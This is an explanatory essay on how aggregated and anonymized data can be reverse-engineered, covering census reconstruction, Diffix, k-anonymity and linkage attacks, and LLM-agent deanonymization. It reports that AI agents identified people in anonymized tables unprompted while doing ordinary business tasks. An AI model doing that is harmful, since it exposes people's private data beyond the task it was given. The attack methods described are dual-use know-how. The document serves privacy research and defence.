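# Do Aggregation and Anonymization Stop Learning Systems from Extracting Strategic Information?

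## What are aggregation and anonymization supposed to hide, and from whom?

Aggregation and anonymization are the two standard ways of sharing data while keeping its sources private. Aggregation replaces many rows of data with a figure computed from them, such as a total or an average. Anonymization keeps the rows but removes or blurs whatever links each one to a person or company. Statistical offices use these methods when they publish census tables, hospitals when they pass patient data to researchers, and companies when they want to compare themselves with competitors. They hope readers can learn about the group without learning about any one person or company in it. How well that works depends on what someone wants to keep secret and on who the reader is, which is increasingly a machine-learning system.

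### One pool of sales records

Suppose eight chicken companies sell to the same supermarkets. Every week each company sends a vendor its sales ledger, which shows who bought what, how much, and at what price. The vendor checks the figures, sorts the products into common categories, and sends each company a report. For an item such as a jumbo tray of marinated drumsticks, the report gives the company's own average price, the industry average, the price in the top quarter of the market, and the company's rank among the eight sellers.

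This resembles a real service. Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, has collected such data from nearly all large American chicken, pork and turkey processors. These details are allegations from a complaint by the US government and six states, which the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) reprints with a proposed settlement. Agri Stats admits nothing in the settlement, and no court has tried the facts.

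The vendor might also train a model on all eight ledgers and use it to recommend prices. RealPage already sells landlords software of this kind. The proposed settlement that the Department of Justice (2025) filed in its case against RealPage in November 2025 defines model training as any analysis of data, "including by machine learning or regression analysis", that creates or adjusts a model to improve its predictions. It treats training separately from "runtime operation", when a landlord asks the finished software for a price. A rival's data can affect the recommendation at either stage, so it can matter even if the software used it only in training.

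A *record* is one row of data, which in this pool is one sale. A *contributor* is a company or institution that supplies many records. An *aggregate* is a statistic computed over many records, like the industry's average price for drumsticks. A *pooled model* is trained on the combined records of several contributors.

*Pseudonymized* data has codes in place of names, or no names at all, but a reader can still tell one source from another. Agri Stats' production reports, for example, identified each plant by a line number instead of its name. *Anonymized* data is supposed to offer stronger protection, so that nobody can trace it to its source by any means reasonably likely to be used.

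That last phrase comes from European privacy law, and *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains how to apply it. The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. They are a draft, open for comment until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft uses "record" to mean everything known about one individual, which may fill several rows. Under the draft, the chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, given the cost and time required and the technology and other information available. The test covers only natural persons, so a finding that data is anonymous in this sense gives no assurance to a chicken company worried about its prices.

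### Four things a reader might learn

The most familiar worry is that data will reveal a fact about one person. Processors sent Agri Stats wage rates and overtime as well as sales, so the data from a plant with only one refrigeration engineer could reveal that engineer's pay.

A reader might instead learn one contributor's figure, such as what one of the eight companies (call it Company C) charged a supermarket last week. A large company is harder to hide than a person in a census table, who is one of thousands. In one report line that the Federal Register reproduces, a single processor accounted for about 19 percent of national sales of an item, and for some items as few as two companies sold anything comparable. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025), which tests its methods on confidential data from the US Bureau of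 Labor Statistics, also identifies large companies as the outliers in business data. It adds that confidentiality requirements for businesses differ from those for people, and that researchers have studied the business requirements much less.

A contributor may also want to hide properties of its whole dataset, such as the share of Company C's sales that goes to restaurants. No single row contains that share, and deleting any one sale would barely change it. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) describes a cloud provider that shares performance logs from its computers and so risks exposing its mix of server types, which is a business secret. Many common safeguards were designed to protect individual records, not properties of the whole dataset. One example in the paper is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one unit's data can change the probability of any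 output.

Last, a reader might learn a fact about the market. The EDPB uses a simple example to explain why privacy law does not restrict such facts. Someone might guess from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement is not about Connor. For harder cases, the EDPB's guidelines suggest producing the same output again without the person's data. If the guess works just as well, it rests on knowledge of the population, and the person is no worse off for being in the dataset.

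This reasoning is sound for Connor but much less reassuring for a company. Agri Stats reported how many breeder chicks the industry had placed on farms. About six months after placement, these chicks start laying the eggs that become broiler chickens. According to the Agri Stats customer manual, as quoted in the Federal Register, the purpose was to "help forecast Broilers & pounds produced for future months". Removing one small company would hardly change the forecast, so by the guidelines' logic the forecast exposes nothing about that company. A competitor deciding whether to expand might still prefer the forecast to a stack of named invoices. Both the forecast and the invoices would be *strategic information*, meaning facts that help one party predict or outmaneuver another.

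A safeguard can stop one of these leaks and leave the others untouched. The table applies the two commonest safeguards to the chicken pool.

| What a reader might learn | Example | If the vendor removes names | If the vendor releases only industry averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about one person | An engineer's pay | Hidden, unless the job is rare enough to point to the engineer | Hidden, unless the average covers very few people |
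| A figure of one contributor | Company C's price for drumsticks | Hidden only while nobody recognizes C's rows | Hidden if many companies sell the item, exposed to the other seller if only two do |
| A property of one contributor's dataset | The share of C's sales that goes to restaurants | Exposed to anyone who recognizes C's rows and counts | Mostly hidden, though a model trained on the same rows may expose it |
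| A fact about the market | Chicken output in six months | Exposed | Exposed, since the average is the fact |

The last column also somewhat overstates the protection, because it assumes that the vendor releases few averages. *Research highlights*, by the privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, describes a theorem from about twenty years ago showing that publishing many reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset lets an attacker reconstruct part of it.

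### Three readers

An example in the EDPB's guidelines shows that what an aggregate reveals depends on what the reader already knows. A company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000 a year. From that total alone, a reader can learn almost nothing about any one engineer. But an internal report states that the company has six engineers, that five of them make up the Product Engineering team, and that this team costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can subtract to find that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, even though both documents contain only aggregates. If the internal report stays restricted and nothing else supplies the missing numbers, under the guidelines there is a privacy failure only with respect to people who can obtain the report.

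For the chicken pool it makes sense to distinguish three readers: an outsider, a contributor and the vendor.

An outsider sees what the vendor publishes or sells to the public. The complaint against Agri Stats in the Federal Register alleges that the company refused to provide its reports to supermarkets, restaurants, farmers and workers, while a subsidiary sold coarser figures more widely. A supermarket chain without the reports also knows what it pays its own suppliers, but it has nothing to compare those prices with.

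Averages and line numbers were supposed to hide each company's data from the other contributors, who were the best equipped to uncover it. A contributor receives the reports and knows its own records, so it can subtract its own figures from any total. If only two companies sell an item, the remainder is the other company's figure. A contributor's staff may also know which competitor runs an unusually large plant or sells a cut that nobody else offers, and such details can identify the company behind a coded row. According to the complaint, Agri Stats made this easier by listing the participating companies and plants, and many processors did work out which rows belonged to whom.

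Aggregation hides nothing from the vendor that does the aggregating, so contributors depend on the vendor's discretion and on whatever rules bind its staff. The complaint alleges that in 2016 an employee of the meat company Cargill asked an Agri Stats account manager about ground turkey prices, and the manager replied with comparisons for named supermarkets. The reply put Cargill's price for one product at the Texas chain H-E-B 24 cents above "other supplier". Cargill knew its own price, so it could subtract 24 cents to get its rival's without breaking any anonymization. The proposed settlement would deny account managers access to the sales data that Agri Stats may still receive for its reports, and would require that this data not identify the buyer.

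A pooled model complicates this division. The vendor trains it on raw records that no contributor may see, then gives the model's answers to every contributor. Checking that the weekly averages are safe does not show what those answers reveal. *Secure computation*, a cryptographic technique, lets companies train a joint model without showing each other their data. But Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020) point out in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* that it ensures only that the parties learn nothing beyond the finished model's answers, and does not limit what those answers reveal about the training data.

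Readers can also gain access or skills they didn't have at first. An outsider can get the vendor's files through a data breach. A contributor who can't re-identify rows can hire someone who can, and the EDPB counts that help among the contributor's own means.

### What a learning system adds

A patient human analyst could do much of what an AI system does with such data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its agents, which matched pseudonymous online profiles to real people using signals that a skilled investigator would recognize. The agents cost $1 to $4 per profile and took minutes where a person might need hours. No company would pay an analyst to test every line of every report against every competitor, but it might let software do so overnight. Cost is also part of the legal test for anonymity. The EDPB expects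 AI agents to make re-identification techniques cheaper to run and scattered public information quicker to collect. As a result, unchanged data that counted as anonymous when a specialist needed several weeks to trace it may lose that status.

AI systems are also good at combining clues that are useless on their own, and they sometimes do it without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents pairs of ten-row tables. One table in each pair was anonymized, and exactly one individual appeared in both. In one version, the user asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, and didn't mention identifying anyone. Claude 4.5 still identified the shared individual in 70 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the type of clue. The rate was 25 to 50 percent for o4-mini and 0 to 25 percent for GPT-5.

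These rates don't measure how often accidental identification happens in office work, because the researchers built every pair of tables to contain a match and every task to need both tables. A privacy-aware system prompt also cut Claude's average rate from 77 to 7 percent, while its task-completion score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Still, a company that receives coded rows about its competitors could end up with names attached to those rows without anyone having decided to look for them.

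Both studies dealt with individuals, so applying their results to companies requires a further inference. Companies leave different traces from people, and there may be less public text to match against. But there are also fewer candidates to consider. A coded row in the chicken pool has eight possible owners, whereas in another of Ko and colleagues' tests, on old Netflix ratings, the agents searched among 1,000 users.

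A model can also learn information that nobody intended it to learn. Zhang and colleagues found that a model could reveal how a sensitive attribute was distributed in a contributor's data even when they left that attribute out of training, because other columns were correlated with it. In their data, for example, gender was correlated with occupation and working hours. If the vendor in the chicken pool deleted the column that marks a buyer as a restaurant or a supermarket, package sizes would probably still distinguish the two.

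The attacker in that study was one of the contributors. It followed the rules of the collaboration, tampered with nothing, and could only query the finished model. But because it knew its own share of the training data, it could combine those records with different guesses about its partner's data, train a model on each combination, and see which guess produced answers like the finished model's.

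## Can totals and averages be turned back into individual figures?

Totals and averages can often be turned back into individual figures, sometimes by subtraction alone. Suppose a vendor reports that five firms charge an average of 102 for the same product. Their prices add up to 5 × 102 = 510. One firm then leaves the pool, the other four keep their prices, and the next report gives an average of 101. The four remaining prices add up to 4 × 101 = 404, so the firm that left was charging 510 − 404 = 106. The two averages reveal this price even though each covers at least four firms.

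The other four firms may have changed their prices. If each had raised its price by 0.5 between the two reports, the calculation would put the leaver's price 2 too low, because the error counts once for every remaining firm. Rounding also introduces error. If the vendor rounds averages to whole numbers, the first sum lies between 507.5 and 512.5 and the second between 402 and 406, so the leaver charged between 101.5 and 110.5, which is still worth knowing. With a hundred firms, the same rounding would leave a range of about 200, too wide to be any use to a competitor.

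Firms inside the pool need less than this. If four of the five share their prices with each other, they can work out the fifth from a single report. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* treats any group of colluding readers as one reader, and a vendor should probably do the same.

### From one subtraction to many equations

Every published total is an equation whose unknowns are the individual figures. With enough equations, a reader can solve for figures that subtracting one total from another would not reveal.

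Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, gives the example of a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Publishing the total staff for "breweries in North Bend" would expose a single business's figure, so the statistical office merges categories until every total covers two businesses. The staff numbers below are invented.

| Published total | Businesses it covers | Employees |
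|---|---|---|
| Beer-related businesses, North Bend | North brewery + North bottler | 17 |
| Beer-related businesses, South Bend | South brewery + South bottler | 29 |
| Breweries, whole county | North brewery + South brewery | 32 |
| Bottlers, whole county | North bottler + South bottler | 14 |
| Publicly owned beer businesses | North brewery + South bottler | 21 |

Adding the North Bend total to the publicly owned total and subtracting the bottlers' total cancels out both bottlers and leaves twice the North brewery's staff: 17 + 21 − 14 = 24. The North brewery therefore employs 12 people, and it follows that the North bottler employs 5, the South brewery 20 and the South bottler 9. Although the office merged categories as it was supposed to, its published totals reveal how many people each of the four businesses employs.

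Without the fifth row, a reader couldn't work out the individual staff numbers. The other four totals give four equations for four unknowns, but one equation is redundant because the two towns and the two industries add up to the same 46 employees. If every business has at least one employee, 13 different sets of staff numbers fit the four totals, with anywhere from 4 to 16 people at the North brewery. The fifth total reduces the 13 to one. A reader who already knew how many people work at any one of the four businesses could work out the other three without it.

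Solving more than a few equations by hand is impractical, but software can handle millions. Working back from published aggregates to the records behind them is called a *reconstruction attack*. Errors in the data might prevent it. Real statistics contain rounding, mistakes and sometimes deliberate noise, and equations with wrong numbers may have no exact solution.

### How much error stops the attack

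Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim answered this question in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). They imagined a database of *n* people with one secret bit each, such as 1 for having a disease and 0 for not having it. Each query counts the 1s in a chosen subset of the people, and the database's answer may be off by at most some amount *E*. The attacker wins by recovering nearly all the bits, which is a deliberately extreme standard. According to Dwork's survey, most people would agree that a method has failed if an attacker can guess the sickle cell status of 99.999 percent of a database's members.

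An attacker with unlimited time can ask about every possible subset and then search for any list of *n* bits that agrees with every answer to within *E*. The search will succeed because the true list does so, and any list it finds must be nearly right. The people who have a 1 in truth and a 0 on the attacker's list form one of the subsets the attacker asked about. The true count for that subset is its full size, and the count on the attacker's list is zero. Both are within *E* of the answer, so the subset contains at most 2*E* people. The same reasoning applies to people who have a 0 in truth and a 1 on the attacker's list, so the list is wrong about at most 4*E* people. For 10,000 people and answers that are off by up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96 percent right.

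Nobody can carry this out, since even 300 people have more subsets than the universe has atoms. Dinur and Nissim's more worrying result is a fast attack that works if the error is somewhat smaller. The attacker asks about random subsets, flipping a coin to decide whether to include each person, and needs only about *n*(log *n*)² queries. Linear programming, a standard method, then finds a number between 0 and 1 for each person such that every sum is within *E* of the answer given, and the attacker rounds each number to 0 or 1. If *E* is well below √*n*, nearly every bit is correct.

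The square root appears because each query picks its subset at random, as if by flipping a coin for each person. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 people, with half the errors too high and half too low. A random subset includes about half of each kind, so the errors mostly cancel, typically leaving a gap of around √1,000 / 2, or 16 people. If the database's answers are accurate to within 3, the gap is large enough to rule out the list in about 70 percent of queries. There may be as many as 2^10,000 bad lists, but each has only a 30 percent chance of passing any one query, so essentially none remain after ten thousand queries. If the answers may be off by 100, however, a gap of 16 is well within the error, and the queries can't rule out the bad list.

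So a publisher who answers very many questions about 10,000 people needs errors of around 100, the square root of 10,000. That is tolerable when the true count is 5,000, and it is about as large as the random sampling error in a survey of 10,000 people. For a group of 25 people, the square root is 5, a fifth of the group, so the statistics become much less accurate. The theorem applies whatever the source of the error. Rounding to the nearest ten in a town of 10,000 adds an error of at most 5, which gives little protection against an attacker who can ask enough questions. Differential privacy is based on deliberately adding random error of the right size.

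The theorem is a limited guide to practice because it assumes that the attacker chooses the subsets and knows who is in each one. A statistical office or a meat-industry vendor, however, chooses which tables to print. Both assumptions held well enough in Diffix, a commercial product.

### Diffix

Diffix, which the German company Aircloak developed with researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, sat between an analyst and a confidential database. The analyst could ask as many questions as they liked, and Diffix added a little noise to each answer. To prevent analysts from repeating a question and averaging the noise away, it added the same noise each time the question was asked. It also added more noise when a question had more conditions.

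Aircloak offered a bounty to anyone who could break the system. Listing a random subset person by person would have required many conditions and therefore added a lot of noise. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, 2018) avoided this by applying some arithmetic to customers' identification numbers and asking for the customers whose results met a simple condition. These queries had few conditions, so the system added little noise, but the customers they selected were random enough for the theorem to apply. Linear programming then recovered a confidential attribute in a real dataset of loans.

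In *When the Signal is in the Noise* (2019), Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues attacked Diffix differently, using the fact that its noise depended on the data and so leaked information about it. On four real datasets, they could infer a private attribute for at least 93 percent of users, and they were right between 93.3 and 97.1 percent of the time. This took a median of 304 queries per person. A version that used at most 32 queries per person could target only 55.4 percent of users, but was right for 91.7 percent of them.

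Diffix was arguably an unusually easy target because it let strangers ask whatever they wanted. The US census is a much better test of ordinary published tables, which are fixed.

### The 2010 census

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count of 308.7 million people (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022, *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*). Before computing the tables, it swapped some households with similar ones in other places to protect privacy. Some tables cover single census blocks, often just the area between a few streets, and others cover tracts, which usually have between 1,200 and 8,000 residents. A typical cell counts the boys under five on one block.

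A few years later the Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own publication. Its staff treated a selection of these tables as equations and used software to find, for every block, a list of residents that fit them. Each reconstructed record gave a person's block, sex, age, race and whether they were Hispanic. The Bureau then compared the lists with the confidential records. A reconstructed record matched a real one exactly for 46 percent of the population, or 71 percent if the age could be off by one year.

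These records have no names, so the Bureau also linked them to commercial databases that list people's names, addresses, ages and sexes. This attached a name to about 138 million records. The Bureau checked the names against its files and confirmed about 52 million, or 17 percent of the population. John Abowd, then its chief scientist, described the results in a 2021 declaration in Alabama's lawsuit to stop the Bureau from using differential privacy. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the 52 million figure led the Bureau to use differential privacy in the 2020 census.

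Of the 138 million names, 86 million were wrong or unconfirmed, and an outsider would have had no way to tell which, so the attack was less dangerous than the total suggests. But the result also understates the danger, because commercial databases from 2010 were patchy. When the Bureau gave its hypothetical attacker names and addresses as good as its own, confirmed matches rose to 179 million.

### Would guessing have done as well?

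Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, had a more basic objection. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they compared the Bureau's experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. On a block with 500 residents, a guess of "a woman aged 34" will probably match somebody, even if the guesser hasn't looked at any tables. In their simulation, more than half of the randomly chosen combinations of age and sex matched someone on the block. When they also assigned everyone on a block its most common race and ethnicity, about 41 percent of the guesses matched someone on all four characteristics, compared with 46 percent for the Bureau using its tables and software.

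This objection is strong against the 46 percent figure but weaker against reconstruction itself, because an overall match rate combines large blocks, where guessing is easy, with small ones, where a random guess rarely matches anyone. Dick and colleagues call the criticism "simply incorrect" for small blocks, but they accept that an attack should have to beat some baseline, and they designed their own study around that requirement.

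The attack uses the same kind of optimization that trains neural networks. It starts from a made-up table of people, computes the census statistics from that table, and measures how far these are from the published ones. Gradient descent then gradually adjusts the made-up people to shrink the difference. It looks for the dataset D′ that minimizes ‖Q(D′) − Q(D)‖, where D is the confidential data and Q(D) is the list of published statistics. A last step rounds everything to valid ages and categories.

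Many different tables may fit the statistics about equally well, so any single reconstruction could be mostly wrong. Dick and colleagues therefore ran the attack many times from different random starting points and ranked each reconstructed record by how often it came back. They reasoned that a record appearing in nearly every table that fits is probably real. Their Bayesian argument for this assumes that each run is a fair draw from all the datasets that could have produced the statistics, which they say is generally unrealistic. The case for the ranking therefore rests on how well it performed.

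They tried it on one tract from each state and on 300 blocks, using the tables from the Bureau's experiment. The true records are secret, so they used a synthetic population of 312 million, released by the Bureau, that resembles the real one. For comparison, they made guesses by drawing people at random from the nation, the right state, the right county and the right tract. For the toughest comparison, they split the target data in half, attacked one half and used the other half, which no real attacker would have, as the guess.

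From a random start, the attack beat every baseline except that last one. When the researchers ignored which block residents lived in, more than 90 percent of the top-ranked records were real, even when the list was half as long as the tract's full list of distinct records. When they started the attack from the held-out half, as the toughest baseline did, it beat that baseline too. So, at least in this synthetic population, the tables reveal facts about particular residents that knowledge of the surrounding population does not provide. All of this ran on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

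Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023), in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, repeated the experiment with the original code and counted how many people share each reconstructed record, which Dick and colleagues had not reported. The top-ranked records were the most common ones. The correlation between a record's rank score and its number of copies was between 0.71 and 0.99, and above 0.96 for blocks. If 50 people on a block have the same age, sex, race and ethnicity, knowing that such a person lives there hardly identifies anyone. The people at real risk are those whose record nobody else on the block shares, about 10 percent in the chosen blocks, and the ranking did not find them. Across its runs, the attack also produced between 4 and 48 times as many kinds of nonexistent people as there were kinds of real ones.

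They add that the 2010 swapping concentrated on unusual households. An unusual household in the reconstructed data might therefore be one whose record the Bureau had moved from another place.

Dick and colleagues answer that being part of a group doesn't protect people who all share the same secret. If the only two 46-year-old married men with a certain education in a survey also have the same income, a reader who reconstructs that record learns the income of both. This is logically right. Sánchez and colleagues quote this argument and reply that it is one invented example with no measurements behind it, which also seems right. Census records contain few secrets that a group could share. Sánchez and colleagues have the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether the confidence ranking finds vulnerable people in census tables.

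### The revised study

The Bureau's second attempt avoids most of these objections. In *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), Abowd and 14 co-authors used 34 published tables and grouped ages into the 38 ranges that the block tables use. At most 20.1 percent of the reconstructed records could differ from the confidential data in even one detail.

More importantly, the published tables allowed only one possible list of residents for 70 percent of blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could verify this from the tables alone. These blocks hold only 31 percent of the population, so they are mostly small. Chance would produce the opposite pattern, because a random guess is more likely to match someone in a block with many residents.

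The study then looked within these blocks at 3.4 million people who were unique on their block and whose race or ethnicity was not the most common one there. Guessing the most common one would be wrong for all of them. The reconstruction got their race and ethnicity right 95 percent of the time, as often as an attacker could have with the confidential records themselves, so the swapping gave them very little protection.

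The 3.4 million people are about 1 percent of the population. They are far fewer than the 52 million, but they are better evidence. The baseline that Ruggles and Van Riper proposed fails on exactly these people, which answers their objection. These people are also not hidden in a crowd, which answers much of Sánchez and colleagues' complaint. A skeptic can still say that a neighbor already knows most people's race, but the Bureau cannot legally publish that information, and a different dataset could have income or health in the same column.

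### When only a few statistics come out

Research from 2025 weakens two of the usual reasons people give for not worrying, both listed by the consultant Damien Desfontaines. The first is that most organizations publish far fewer than 150 billion numbers, and the second is that an attacker can't be sure which records are right.

*Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for recovering individual facts rather than whole datasets. It assumes that many possible datasets fit the published figures and looks for facts that hold in all of them. A program proposes a claim, such as that a block contains a household of a certain kind, and a solver searches for a dataset that fits every published figure but makes the claim false. If none exists, the attacker can be certain that the claim is true. In the brewery county, for example, 13 sets of staff numbers remain possible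 without the fifth total, but the South brewery has at least 16 employees in every one, which may be all a competitor needs to know. In tests on household data from the census, the method found claims that were certain to be true even when the published information was sparse.

Many attackers don't need certainty. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) built an attack called DeSIA for releases with a small, fixed set of statistics. The attacker knows some of a target's attributes, such as age and sex, and wants to learn one more. Sometimes the published figures logically determine that attribute. When they don't, DeSIA estimates it using the same kinds of figures calculated from simulated datasets. In tests on the Bureau's synthetic population, it did much better than attacks that try to reconstruct records first. It identified 14 percent of the people who had the attribute while wrongly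 flagging only 1 in 1,000 of those who did not.

Most people were therefore safe from the attack, but its identifications were reliable. If half of a population of 2,000 has the attribute, the attack names about 140 people correctly and one person wrongly. It is less reliable for rare attributes. If only 1 percent of 100,000 people have the attribute, it again names about 140 correctly but also about 99 wrongly. About 59 percent of its identifications are then right, which might be accurate enough for someone choosing people to defraud.

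DeSIA is also closer than the census attacks to the situation a company faces in a data pool. A weekly report contains a few dozen figures, and its reader already knows a lot about the other companies and wants to find one particular number.

### What the Census Bureau plans for 2030

The Bureau responded to its first experiment by adding random noise to most of the detailed 2020 data, though not to the state totals used to divide up seats in Congress. Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau tried several ways of stopping the attack and chose the one that kept the statistics most useful. Many users still disliked the result. Sánchez and colleagues point out that the published data include blocks with more households than people and blocks with residents but no adults.

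Until this year the Bureau planned to use differential privacy again in 2030, according to Dwork. On June 4, 2026 the Secretary of Commerce ruled it out. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans "noise infusion" from everything the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. They are to prefer "coarsening", which means rounding, merging categories or giving ranges, and may withhold figures as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban extends to swapping and synthetic data, which rules out the method used in 2010 as well as the one used in 2020. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say that this moves protection back toward the standards of the 1980 census.

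The details for 2030 are still open. Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reports on a public session with the Bureau's leaders in August. Some products may still use probabilistic rounding, which could turn a 13 into a 10 or a 15 at random, but the 2030 census may not. The Bureau expects to release a trial dataset in mid-to-late 2027 and to make decisions in 2028. It has not yet announced how it will measure disclosure risk without the accounting that differential privacy provided.

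The legal duty of confidentiality has not changed. At the August session, the Bureau's leaders said that reconstructing and re-identifying people's answers remains unacceptable. The order's supporters want the Bureau to publish the numbers it collected. They also argue that users can see where a figure is missing or rounded, which is a real advantage over noise. But coarsened figures can still reveal individual ones, as Dwork's brewery totals did for all four businesses. (Dwork is not neutral here, as a pioneer of differential privacy and a co-author of the confidence-ranking study, but anyone can check the arithmetic.) Withholding a figure has the same weakness. If a table gives a total of 100 and two of its three parts, 40 and 57, readers can work out that the missing part is 3, so the office has to withhold another figure as well.

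Coarsening does work if the office does enough of it, because the reader eventually has too few equations to solve for the individual figures. But the loss of detail hurts small places. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), a briefing for people who use public data, notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and that schools which plan by single years of age may get only five- or ten-year groups. Accounts differ on how much data will disappear. Hart came away from the August session reassured that the Bureau was not discontinuing any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, drawing on notes taken at the same session, reports that officials confirmed they would pull entire datasets.

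### What makes a release vulnerable

The number of statistics matters most, and it grows faster than publishers tend to expect. Dick and colleagues also attacked survey data with 16 columns per person. Counting people by every pair of columns takes 5,154 statistics, and counting them by every three columns takes 144,910. Statistics also accumulate in a weekly report to companies, because readers can keep old issues. Figures other than totals can also be combined to reveal individual prices. For example, a company that charges 106 might learn from its report that it is the second most expensive of eight. If it raises its price to 107 and moves up to first while no other company changes its price, it knows that its most expensive rival charges between 106 and 107.

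The more precise these figures are, the more they reveal. An extra decimal place on an average narrows the range for a leaver's price tenfold, and it rarely helps anyone run a business. Replacing an office's tables with artificial records that add up to the same totals gives no extra protection because, as Dick and colleagues point out, an attacker can recompute the totals.

Small groups are vulnerable because each member makes up so much of the total and few combinations of members fit that total. A resident of a large block may have the same record as dozens of neighbors, but no two chicken processors have the same sales ledger. Requiring a minimum number of contributors for every figure helps protect a single figure, but the leaver's price of 106 came from comparing two averages, one over five firms and the other over four.

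A publisher has some control over all of this, but much less over what readers already know. In the Bureau's first experiment, better lists of names and addresses more than tripled the confirmed identifications, even though the Bureau had published no additional statistics.

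## Does removing names keep the source of a record unknown?

Removing names hides the source of a record only from readers who can't identify it from the remaining details. In the 2010 census experiment, the Census Bureau's staff put names on reconstructed records by looking up each person's block, age and sex in commercial databases. The same method works on records that an organization deliberately publishes without names. Researchers call it a *linkage attack*, in which the attacker matches nameless records to named ones through details that both contain.

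### How ordinary details add up

A name or an email address identifies a person directly. *Quasi-identifiers*, such as a postcode, a birth date or a job title, identify a person only in combination, but a few can be enough. Rijo (2026) recounts the best-known result in *Explaining de-identification*. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney reported that 87 percent of Americans in the 1990 census had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Philippe Golle later got 61 percent from the same census and could not explain the gap, because Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about its method.

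Either figure is plausible. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 2 × 365 × 80 = 58,400 possible combinations. If birth dates are evenly distributed, a resident of a ZIP code with 10,000 people has an 84 percent chance of being the only person there with their combination. In a ZIP code with 30,000 people, the chance is 60 percent.

People's tastes can identify them too. In 2006 Netflix released a large set of movie ratings for a contest, with numbers in place of customers' names. Two years later Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings was enough to match customers to public profiles on the movie site IMDb. Their method scored each candidate on the movies it shared with the target, giving more weight to obscure ones. They accepted the top candidate as a match only if (best score − second-best score) / σ was large enough, where σ is the spread of the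 scores. Some candidate always has the highest score, so a high score is weak evidence of a match unless the second-best score is much lower.

### Hiding in a group

Sweeney's remedy was *k-anonymity*. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others, so a reader who knows someone's quasi-identifiers can only narrow the search to a group of at least k records. The publisher does this by making values less precise, for example by replacing a birth date with a decade. In this invented hospital table, k is 3.

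| Group | Postcode begins | Age | Diagnoses of the three patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4710 | 30–39 | Asthma, diabetes, depression |
| B | 4711 | 40–49 | Cancer, cancer, cancer |

Everyone in group B has cancer, so someone who knows that a 45-year-old neighbor is in the group learns the neighbor's diagnosis without working out which row is the neighbor's. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) describe this as a homogeneity attack in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*. Group A looks safer because its patients have different illnesses, but a colleague who knows that a 34-year-old patient in it has neither asthma nor diabetes can conclude that the patient has depression. A second table can also reveal the diagnosis. If another hospital treated the same patient for the same illness and published a table in which the patient's group has depression, epilepsy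 and migraine, the patient must have depression, because it is the only illness in both groups.

Stricter versions of the rule require several different diagnoses in every group. This fixes group B but not group A, which already has three. Every version also works only if the publisher correctly guesses which columns a reader might know. A hospital can reasonably guess that a reader might know a patient's age and postcode. On Netflix, a friend or colleague might know any of a customer's ratings, which are also what the customer wants to hide. Blurring the ratings until every customer's record matched another's would leave little worth publishing.

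### Matching people by what they write

The Netflix attack needed structured data, but most of what people leave online is prose. Language models can read prose, and the February 2026 study by Lermen and colleagues measured how much difference this makes to re-identifying people.

The researchers first tested agents that searched the web. They removed the names, links and handles from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The agents identified 226 of the users correctly and named the wrong person for 25. The researchers also tested the agents on redacted interviews with scientists, published by the AI company Anthropic. The agents appear to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, but the researchers had no list of correct answers and had to judge the matches themselves.

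An agent's success depends partly on a search engine that outsiders cannot inspect, so the researchers also built a four-stage attack. First, a model *extracts* a short profile of someone's work, interests and habits from their posts. The attack then *searches* for candidates by converting every profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and shortlisting the nearest 15 or 100. Next, a model *reasons* about the shortlist and picks one candidate or none. In two of the three tests, a stronger model then checks the match. Finally, *calibration* ranks the proposed matches by confidence, so that the attacker can keep only the top ones.

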